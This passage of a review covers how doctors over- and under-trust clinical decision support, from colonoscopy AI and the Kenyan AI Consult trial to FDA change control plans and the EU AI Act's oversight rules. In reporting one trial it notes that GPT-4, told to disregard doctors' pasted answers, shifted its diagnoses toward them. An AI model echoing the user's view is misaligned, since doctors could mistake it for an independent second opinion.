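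Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas improved faster than before, while the weaker ones did not. However, doctors may improve over three years through practice alone.

AI might do more good while a doctor is still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors trained with AI to three trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts during training had taught them to look carefully.

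This comparison is weaker than its 6,000 patients suggest, because the training differed between only six people. One unusually talented doctor among the three could account for much of the gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an October 2026 analysis of five randomised trials, confirms that AI helps beginners while they are using it. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

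### How an accurate prediction can mislead a rational doctor

Even when a prediction is accurate, a doctor can draw a harmful conclusion from it. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. If the model learned from patients who had hardly any treatment, a strong treatment might give this patient more time. If it learned from patients who had the strongest treatment available, more treatment would probably only add to the suffering. The right decision therefore depends on how those earlier patients were treated, which the prediction doesn't include.

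Nyberg and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model with two steps. A simulated doctor first uses the prediction to update beliefs about how well the treatment works, following Bayes' theorem. The doctor then chooses the treatment that those updated beliefs favour. In the simulation, survival in months follows this equation, apart from a little random variation:

survival = 12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose

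The true effect is one extra month per unit of dose. A patient weighs 80 kg. Similar patients in the past received about 12 units, so they lived for 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months, which the model correctly predicts. The doctor has to choose between 10 and 20 units, and will give the higher dose only if it should add more than five months.

Suppose that the doctor starts with the right belief about the effect, one month per unit, but wrongly thinks that past patients received 30 units. The doctor then expects a prediction of 34 months. When the prediction turns out to be 16, the obvious explanation is that the treatment is much weaker than it seemed. In this simplified version, the doctor is certain about the past dose and takes the effect entirely from the prediction:

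| | Doctor who knows the past dose was 12 units | Doctor who believes it was 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Effect that would explain 16 months | 12 ÷ 12 = 1 month per unit | 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4 months per unit |
| Expected gain from 20 units instead of 10 | 10 months | 4 months |
| Dose chosen | 20 units | 10 units |
| Patient's actual survival | 24 months | 14 months |

Without the prediction, the second doctor would have kept the right belief about the treatment and given 20 units. The patient loses ten months because of the accurate prediction. In the full simulation, the doctor is less certain and considers several explanations at once, such as a weaker treatment and lower past doses, but a false belief about past treatment can still lead to the wrong dose.

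The same reasoning can also help a doctor who knows the past dose but underrates the treatment, because the doctor learns from the prediction that the treatment works better than expected. In the simulations, such doctors corrected their beliefs and chose better doses. Small mistakes about past treatment often did no harm, because the expected gain stayed above five months.

The doctor needs to know how the patients in the training data were treated. Better calibration would not solve the problem, because the prediction in the example is already right for patients treated as they were in the past. Clearer thinking would not solve it either, since the simulated doctor makes no errors of logic. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was dangerous for much the same reason, because it reflected the intensive care that patients with asthma had received.

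These results come from simulations with simple equations and a single prediction. Real doctors don't apply Bayes' theorem to every prediction they read, and many would probably not revise their view of a treatment because of one patient's forecast. The model shows that this kind of harm is possible, but it doesn't measure how common the harm is.

### Remedies for over-trust

Researchers have tested few remedies directly. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of one remedy in 72 AI-trained doctors. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a trust rating for each recommendation, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. The rating was the average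 of scores from three language models of different families.

The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the loss in the earlier Pakistani trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The test may overstate how well the traffic light works, because the researchers put the errors in by hand and other language models may spot such errors easily. A case that is hard enough to mislead ChatGPT without inserted errors may also mislead the other three models, and the light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis. The doctors also saw both kinds of warning together, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

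Another common proposal is for doctors to write down their own diagnosis before they see the system's. Sánchez recommends this but notes that nobody has evaluated how it affects diagnostic performance. It should reduce anchoring but may reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. The air ambulance crews in the trauma study gave their own estimates before they saw the network's, and its prediction then hardly improved how they ranked patients. Writing down a diagnosis first therefore makes most sense where wrong advice is common or especially dangerous.

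To address the problem in the 2-Step Agent model, Nyberg and colleagues propose an audit before a hospital starts using a system. The hospital would ask its doctors what they believe about the training data, including how past patients were treated, and simulate the decisions that would follow. It could then correct the beliefs that lead to harm. Nobody has yet tried this with real doctors. An easier first step would be to add a sentence next to each prediction stating what treatment the past patients received.

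Sánchez also suggests that units using AI should regularly check how well their doctors do without it. This would work better for a whole department than for one doctor, because a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, is hard to distinguish from chance in a small number of examinations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before introducing AI and another 800 afterwards. In the Norwegian study, no doctor did more than 325 examinations in any phase.

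## Doctors who set right advice aside: evidence on under-trust

Doctors also lose the benefit of a good system when they ignore it. Most figures on how often this happens are for medication alerts, because the software records each one a doctor dismisses. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study of drug interaction alerts in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%.

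### How many overrides are mistakes

Overriding an alert shows under-trust only if the alert was right, and many alerts aren't worth following. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists checked 647 alerts at a German university hospital, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. The content was correct in 535 (83%), but only 105 (16% of all those checked) mattered for the patient concerned. For example, the software correctly warned that candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium too far, but the pharmacists judged the alert irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. A more cautious reviewer might have counted some of these alerts as relevant, since potassium can rise later. Even so, most of the alerts were of little use, although the hospital had switched off 12 of the software's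 19 types of check before introducing it.

When so few alerts are relevant, the same high override rate can reflect very different levels of under-trust. Suppose doctors override 870 of 1,000 alerts (87%), and 160 of the 1,000 are worth acting on. If the 130 alerts they accept are all good ones, they miss 30 of the 160, an under-trust rate of 19%. If they accept alerts at random, they miss about 139, a rate of 87%.

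The German doctors were willing to take advice from people, accepting 225 of the 244 changes (92%) that pharmacists suggested. The alerts prompted some of these suggestions, but most came from the pharmacists' own review. A colleague on a ward round is harder to dismiss than a message on a screen, but the pharmacists had also filtered out the irrelevant warnings.

Some overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them, and in 650 of these cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are reasonable steps, but a doctor can also pick one from the menu just to close the alert quickly.

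Doctors override some specific warnings much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of them, and nearly all of those overrides (845 of 882) were for patients who already had such a drug on record. For other patients, doctors overrode about 4%. The doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again, although the figures don't show whether these patients had tolerated it.

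The clearest evidence of under-trust comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Its clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of the country's primary care, use AI Consult, a tool in which the language model GPT-4o checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from a randomised trial and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The clinicians followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. They therefore ignored at least 150 of the 918 sound alerts (16%), even if the other 82 were all among those ignored.

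The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored the alert in only 232 cases, so many of those who partly followed an alert must have left out something the panel thought important.

The trial covered 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the difference slightly favoured the tool but was not statistically significant. Clinicians' failure to heed alerts may have weakened the tool's effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

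### Confidence and unread advice

Alerts appear unprompted, but many systems give advice only when a clinician asks. Doctors who feel sure are unlikely to ask, even if they are often wrong, like the junior doctors in the Dutch fracture study that Hasman cites.

Vissers, Biert and colleagues (1996), in *Effects of a supportive protocol processing system (ProtoVIEW) on clinical behaviour*, followed all eight surgical residents who regularly worked in one emergency department, with the hospital's treatment protocol on a computer in some periods and on paper in others. When the residents had to consult the computer, they changed their treatment towards the protocol almost four times as often as in the paper periods. So they were willing to act on the advice once they had read it. However, a protocol for treating fractures is useful only if the doctor has identified the fracture, and treatment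 seemed to improve only for patients whose diagnosis was correct.

Penda Health had a similar experience. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians had to click a button to get advice from the first version of AI Consult, and clicked it in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, so clinicians got advice even when they felt sure.

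In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the alerts hardly acted on them. Between 35 and 40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same rate as among colleagues without access to the tool, whose alerts the software generated but kept hidden.

Doctors can also read a prediction and adjust their own estimate only partway towards it, as the air ambulance crews did when they still overestimated the risk of clotting failure.

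### Trials in which AI alone did better

Doctors who reject enough good advice can end up less accurate than the system advising them. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues drew attention to this problem. As Sánchez reports, 50 American doctors worked through written cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half without. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but didn't test these explanations.

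GPT-4 is now an old model, and researchers have since tried other ways for doctors to work with AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues varied whether the doctor or the AI went first. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) showed doctors GPT-5's suggestions on difficult kidney cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave skin specialists multiple-choice questions and CORA, a system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook.

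| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, mean score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, right diagnosis among the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, right answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In the three later trials AI helped the doctors considerably, but in none of them did they overtake it. The gap in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. The last figure in the table follows from the counts that Chanda and colleagues give for the doctors' 736 answers:

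| Doctor's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 |

If the doctors had always accepted CORA's answer, they would have been right 644 times (87.5%). If they had always chosen correctly between CORA's answer and their own, they would have been right 692 times (94%), so their own judgment could still improve on CORA's answers. They were actually right 608 times. They failed to adopt CORA's right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where it could have corrected them, and gave up their own right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. They therefore lost more than three times as many right answers through under-trust as through over-trust.

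The kidney trial had even more under-trust. GPT-5's suggestion was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, and doctors corrected only 85 of them (48%). Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But 69 is roughly the total number of right first answers in that group, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so the figure doesn't show how often doctors resisted wrong advice.

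Neither that trial nor Everett's found that experience significantly affected the results. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to rule out an effect.

#### Changing the order of work

Everett and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that set out its points of agreement with the doctor and criticised each diagnosis. Seventy doctors took part. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other worked alone first and then revised their answers after seeing it. The first group scored 85% overall and the second 82%, which was not a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

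This suggests that writing down a diagnosis first, a commonly proposed remedy for over-trust, can make doctors less open to good advice. But the order also affected the AI. Doctors in the second group pasted in their own answers with the case, and although GPT-4 was instructed to disregard them, its answers seem to have shifted towards the doctors'. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

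Such a doctor gets less new advice and may mistake a repetition of their own view for a second opinion. Developers could largely avoid this by letting the doctor answer first but hiding that answer from the model until it has given its own. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

#### Training doctors to use AI

The largest gain in any of these trials came from Pakistan. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 doctors who had all taken a course on AI. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, they scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. KAUST's talk announcement, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), credits this gain to the training. But both groups had the training, so the comparison shows what the language model added. To show whether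 the course reduced under-trust, the trial would also have needed an untrained group with the same model. AHRQ, the American agency for research on health care quality, calls training essential to avoid both under- and over-reliance, which is plausible but still needs such a test.

#### What the pooled evidence adds

Pooled trial results are still largely inconclusive. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten suitable studies published by June 2025. Doctors working with a language model scored 4.9 points higher on diagnosis and management than doctors without one, but this estimate comes from only two studies. A new study's result would probably fall between 32 points worse and 41 points better. In studies that also tested AI alone, doctors with AI did not always outperform the AI.

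Studies that measure different things are also hard to combine. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found inconsistent definitions of effectiveness.

A group can do better than its best member if the members make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combined answers from several people and several AI systems were the most reliable, because people could often compensate where AI failed, and vice versa. This method combines independent answers, so it doesn't depend on one doctor deciding whether to trust the AI. But it requires several people to diagnose each case, which few clinics could manage for routine patients.

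#### What written cases leave out

"AI alone" is a slightly misleading label for these results, because someone had already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and written down what mattered. Everett and colleagues point out that gathering this information is a core part of diagnosis, and that language models may have an advantage on neatly written cases because they were trained on similar texts. Real records are incomplete and may describe several illnesses. The trials therefore show that doctors should often have taken the AI's advice once both had the facts, but not that a clinic would do better without doctors.

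### Why doctors reject advice, and what might help

#### Doubt about where the knowledge comes from

Perkins and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical evidence framework for Bayesian networks*, say that clinicians make little use of prognostic models, even accurate ones, partly because they can't see what the models are based on. They propose displaying the medical evidence beside the network, including studies that conflict with it and evidence about factors the builders left out. A doctor could then look up why an arrow runs from damaged tissue to clotting failure, and whether any study disagrees.

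They illustrated the idea with the trauma bleeding network, but as of December 2026 no known study had tested whether it changes clinicians' decisions. It could also give false reassurance, because the prediction for a particular patient can be wrong even when each arrow has excellent evidence behind it. The network's predictions were often wrong for patients with catastrophic head injuries. Showing what the network leaves out could help, if busy doctors read that part.

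CORA's citations are a related kind of display, and Chanda and colleagues did measure how doctors responded to them. After seeing CORA's answer, each doctor judged whether the cited passages supported it, then kept or changed their own answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
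| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Convincing citations were associated with less under-trust and much more over-trust. The doctors had some reason to rely on them, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation and on 66% of the others. But a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and doctors often didn't notice when this was the case.

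The second row contains only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations, so the table can't prove that the citations caused the changes. A doctor who was already inclined to believe CORA may have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues cite other work in which non-experts trusted answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. They recommend an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that support the answer, only match its topic, or contradict it.

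#### Time and timing

Advice also takes time to read. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial of 92 doctors. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on treatment decisions than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case, which would add about 40 minutes to a day with 20 patients.

The Kenyan tool was much quicker, though not at first. Korom and colleagues watched clinicians at work and found that its replies had slowed as more people used it. The developers reduced the average response time to under three seconds. In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without the tool.

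Advice can also come too late. In early tests, AI Consult checked a visit only when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The developers changed the check to run whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, and coached clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit to write them during it.

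Legal risk could push doctors toward either following advice or rejecting it. Rejecting a warning leaves a record that the doctor saw it, but a doctor who follows bad advice may still be liable for the result. None of these trials measured how much legal risk affects doctors' decisions.

#### Past false alarms

Doctors who dismiss many useless alerts may start to dismiss all of them by habit, including the few that could prevent harm. The most direct remedy is to show fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose doctors received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by three-quarters, and doctors accepted the remaining ones more readily.

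Hospitals can also make serious alerts harder to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's system stopped the prescription after 97% of mandatory alerts, 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. Doctors have little choice about a mandatory alert, so these figures don't measure trust. A mistaken mandatory alert would probably stop a good prescription just as reliably.

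Penda combined several remedies. It made red alerts less frequent, for instance by no longer requiring a fuller medical history than its clinicians normally take. Skilled users of the tool coached their colleagues, and managers told each clinician how often their visits ended with an unresolved red alert and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits that ended this way fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at about 40% among those who could not. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, found that it reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% in the weeks after the changes.

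This is the best evidence that a clinic can reduce under-trust in daily work, although it doesn't show which changes helped. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts could also encourage over-trust, because the easiest way to rise in the ranking is to follow every red alert, including the wrong ones. Korom and colleagues found no case in the clinics' safety reports where the tool's advice had caused harm, but they did not measure how often clinicians followed wrong alerts. The ranking also had limited influence on the clinicians who ignored the most advice. Their rate of unresolved alerts began to rise again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest in the tool.

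## Changing and supervising a system already in use: the American and European rules

Penda's developers made their alerts faster and less frequent while clinicians were using them. Changing the advice itself is riskier, because researchers haven't tested the new version. But leaving a system unchanged is risky too, because its accuracy can fall over time.

### Why accuracy falls

Researchers call this problem drift. It can happen when treatment habits change. The trauma network predicted too few transfusions, probably because doctors had become more willing to give blood since its builders collected their data. The patients can also change, for example when a nearby clinic closes and its milder cases come to the hospital instead. So can the way staff record information. If a new form prompts them to ask every patient about chest pain, the records will contain more "yes" answers even though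 the patients are no sicker, and a score that counts chest pain will overstate their risk.

Hospitals can look for drift by regularly comparing predicted risks with what happens to patients. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed plans for such monitoring in draft guidance in 2025. When predictions and outcomes diverge, retraining the model on recent patients can help, but it can also go badly wrong if the model has changed how doctors treat those patients.

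### How a successful warning comes to look false

A hypothetical score predicts kidney injury after surgery and warns the doctor when the risk is 20% or more. It gives a group of 100 patients a risk of 40%, which is correct if nobody intervenes. Doctors respond to the warning by adjusting fluids and stopping drugs that harm the kidneys, which prevents three-quarters of the injuries.

| | Before the score | Score in use | After naive retraining |
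|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the score gives | none | 40% | 10% |
| Patients who get preventive care | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Kidney injuries | 40 | 10 | 40 |

In the second column, 90 of the 100 warnings look like false alarms, and the score seems to overstate the risk fourfold. An algorithm that retrains on these records estimates the risk for such patients at 10%, so the warnings stop. Doctors no longer give the preventive care, and 30 more patients are injured. The next retraining would restore the warnings, and the cycle could start again.

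An ordinary test would not catch the mistake. The retrained score gives a risk of 10%, and 10% of recent patients were injured, so its calibration looks perfect. The score is correct for patients who receive preventive care, but the doctor needs to know what will happen without that care. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project had the same fault.

Developers can reduce the problem by recording who received the preventive care. Suppose doctors ignore the warning for 20 of the 100 patients. If these patients are like the rest, eight of them will be injured (40%), compared with eight of the 80 who receive care (10%). Developers can then estimate the original risk from the untreated patients. But doctors probably ignore warnings mostly for patients who look healthier, so their injury rate may understate the risk. If doctors follow every warning, there is no untreated group, and developers have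 to rely on older records or a trial.

### The American change control plan

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally go back to FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 exempts changes that FDA has approved in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI: the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The current version, which FDA reissued in August 2025, keeps these three parts.

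Suppose the kidney score analyses the continuous blood pressure trace from the operating theatre, which makes it a medical device. A plan for updating it every year might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Contents for the kidney score |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Every January, recalculate the weights of the same inputs from recent patients. Keep the same purpose and patient group, and give every hospital the same version. |
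| Method | Collect records from ten hospitals, including who received preventive care. Train on seven hospitals and keep the other three for testing. Release the update only if sensitivity is at most two percentage points below the original's and false alarms do not increase. Tell users what changed. |
| Assessment of effects | Weigh the benefit of current weights against the risks, such as unlearning a useful warning or doing worse for a small group of patients. Explain how the tests would detect each problem. |

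If an update fails its tests and the makers can't resolve the failure, they must record the failure and not release the update. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version, to prevent a slow decline in performance. If sensitivity falls from 85% to 83.5% in the first year and to 82% in the second, each update loses only 1.5 points, but the second is three points below the original and fails that comparison.

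Makers have to follow the method in their plan as well as its list of changes. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so it needs a new FDA review. In another, retrained monitoring software can predict a patient's collapse, whereas the original could only detect its onset. The company can't advertise this ability without a new review.

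*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real software update that followed similar rules. The update was for Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, and it had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original device. The developers also put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not appreciably worse for subgroups of patients.

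Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%), more than half of them in radiology. As of December 2026, there was no known reliable total for all years. The count doesn't show how many companies have used their plans to change anything.

### Locked or continually updated

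A locked system gives the same answer to the same inputs until someone releases a new version. The main argument for locking, given in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, is that a system that keeps learning could diverge from the version FDA reviewed, so the evidence for its safety might no longer apply. Locking also helps doctors, who can't learn which kinds of cases a system tends to get wrong if those keep changing.

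On the other side, *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that approving a fixed version once is not enough for AI, because models change as they meet new data. This is true of systems that learn in use, but most of the clinical systems described so far change only when people change them. Drift is a better reason to update those. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the surgeons' society SAGES gives a more practical reason for planned updates, warning that without them, repeated reviews could delay improvements that would help patients.

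FDA allows a plan to provide for yearly updates to a mostly locked device or for continuous updates. It will also consider changes that software makes automatically, though it prefers that they stay within stated limits.

Frequent updates can also make a score follow chance variation. Suppose a hospital retrains the kidney score every month, using only the ten new patients to whom it gave a 40% risk. Even if their true risk without preventive care is still 40%, two or fewer of the ten will have a kidney injury in about one month in six. The retrained score would then put the risk at 20% or less, although the true risk had not changed. Giving older data more weight, as in the formula for combining an expert's estimate with patient records, would make the score steadier but slower to reflect real drift. For most clinical scores, a yearly update with a fixed test seems a sensible compromise,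 provided that someone can withdraw a dangerous version at once.

### Decision support that FDA does not regulate as a device

Much decision support needs no such plan because it is not legally a medical device. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software for health professionals escapes regulation as a device if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

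| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | Uses one blood pressure reading | Analyses a CT scan or a continuous glucose trace |
| Uses recognised medical information | Uses symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines | Uses genetic variants with no established relevance |
| Supports a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | Lists treatments in order of priority | Gives a specific directive |
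| Enables the professional to independently review the basis of the advice | Shows which guideline it used and how the patient fits it | Sounds an alarm for sepsis, which needs urgent action |

The fourth condition matters most for over-trust. It is meant to ensure that clinicians rely mainly on their own judgement when they decide about a patient. The FDA recommends that developers state in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, how they built it, which patients' data they used and how well it did in tests. This applies even if the software is complex or its details are a trade secret. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. For example, software that calculates a kidney score could display a warning when it has no recent blood test result.

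#### What changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new text on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

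The first important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, according to NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA warned that a single answer could cause automation bias where a list of options might not. Such software still fails the third condition, but FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which closely resembles MYCIN. However, FDA would probably still regulate such a program if it were used for meningitis, because treatment is urgent.

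*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation, explains the second change: urgency no longer counts under the third condition but still counts under the fourth, because a hurried clinician has too little time to review the advice. A program that predicts future heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure can therefore avoid enforcement, but one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours can't.

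### Whether doctors use the chance to review advice

To meet the fourth condition, a developer has to make review possible, but does not have to show that doctors carry it out or that it catches errors. FDA's guidance does mention that developers may sometimes need to test the software with users.

The experiments on over-trust give little reason to assume that a review will catch errors. Planted errors misled the Pakistani doctors despite their AI course. Skin specialists who found CORA's citations convincing often changed a right answer to a wrong one, even though citations seem an ideal basis for review.

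More time alone isn't enough, since the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment had no time limit and still followed wrong advice, most often when it came as a list. That result rests on few cases, but it casts doubt on the idea that a list protects doctors better than a single answer. FDA's greater tolerance of single answers may therefore do less harm than its 2022 warning implied. The new policy is weak in a different way, because someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and a program that is wrong about the patient may also be wrong about this.

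Some information seems to help, such as the accuracy figures and trust ratings shown beside ChatGPT's advice in the later trial. The evidence therefore supports giving clinicians such information, but not assuming that they can catch mistakes because they have it. A more direct test would be to give typical users some wrong advice with the proposed explanation and count how often they follow the advice.

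### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent body's assessment before sale. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

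The right to override is useful only if doctors recognise wrong advice, which training alone doesn't ensure. Article 14 doesn't explicitly address doctors trusting the system too little. A hospital could satisfy its wording by showing a warning about automation bias on every screen, but this might make doctors reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

Article 15 of the Act requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a problem known as feedback loops. Under Article 43, changes to such a system don't require a new assessment if the developer specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them, much as under an American change control plan.

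None of these duties applies to medical devices yet, because an amending regulation postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, a year later than the Act first set. High-risk systems that the Act lists separately, such as those for emergency patient triage, have until 2 December 2027. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission may limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already contains similar ones, so the final duties could differ from those in the present text.

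Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. This lets hospitals keep tools they depend on, but it also gives developers a reason to postpone a major update, even when drift has made one necessary.
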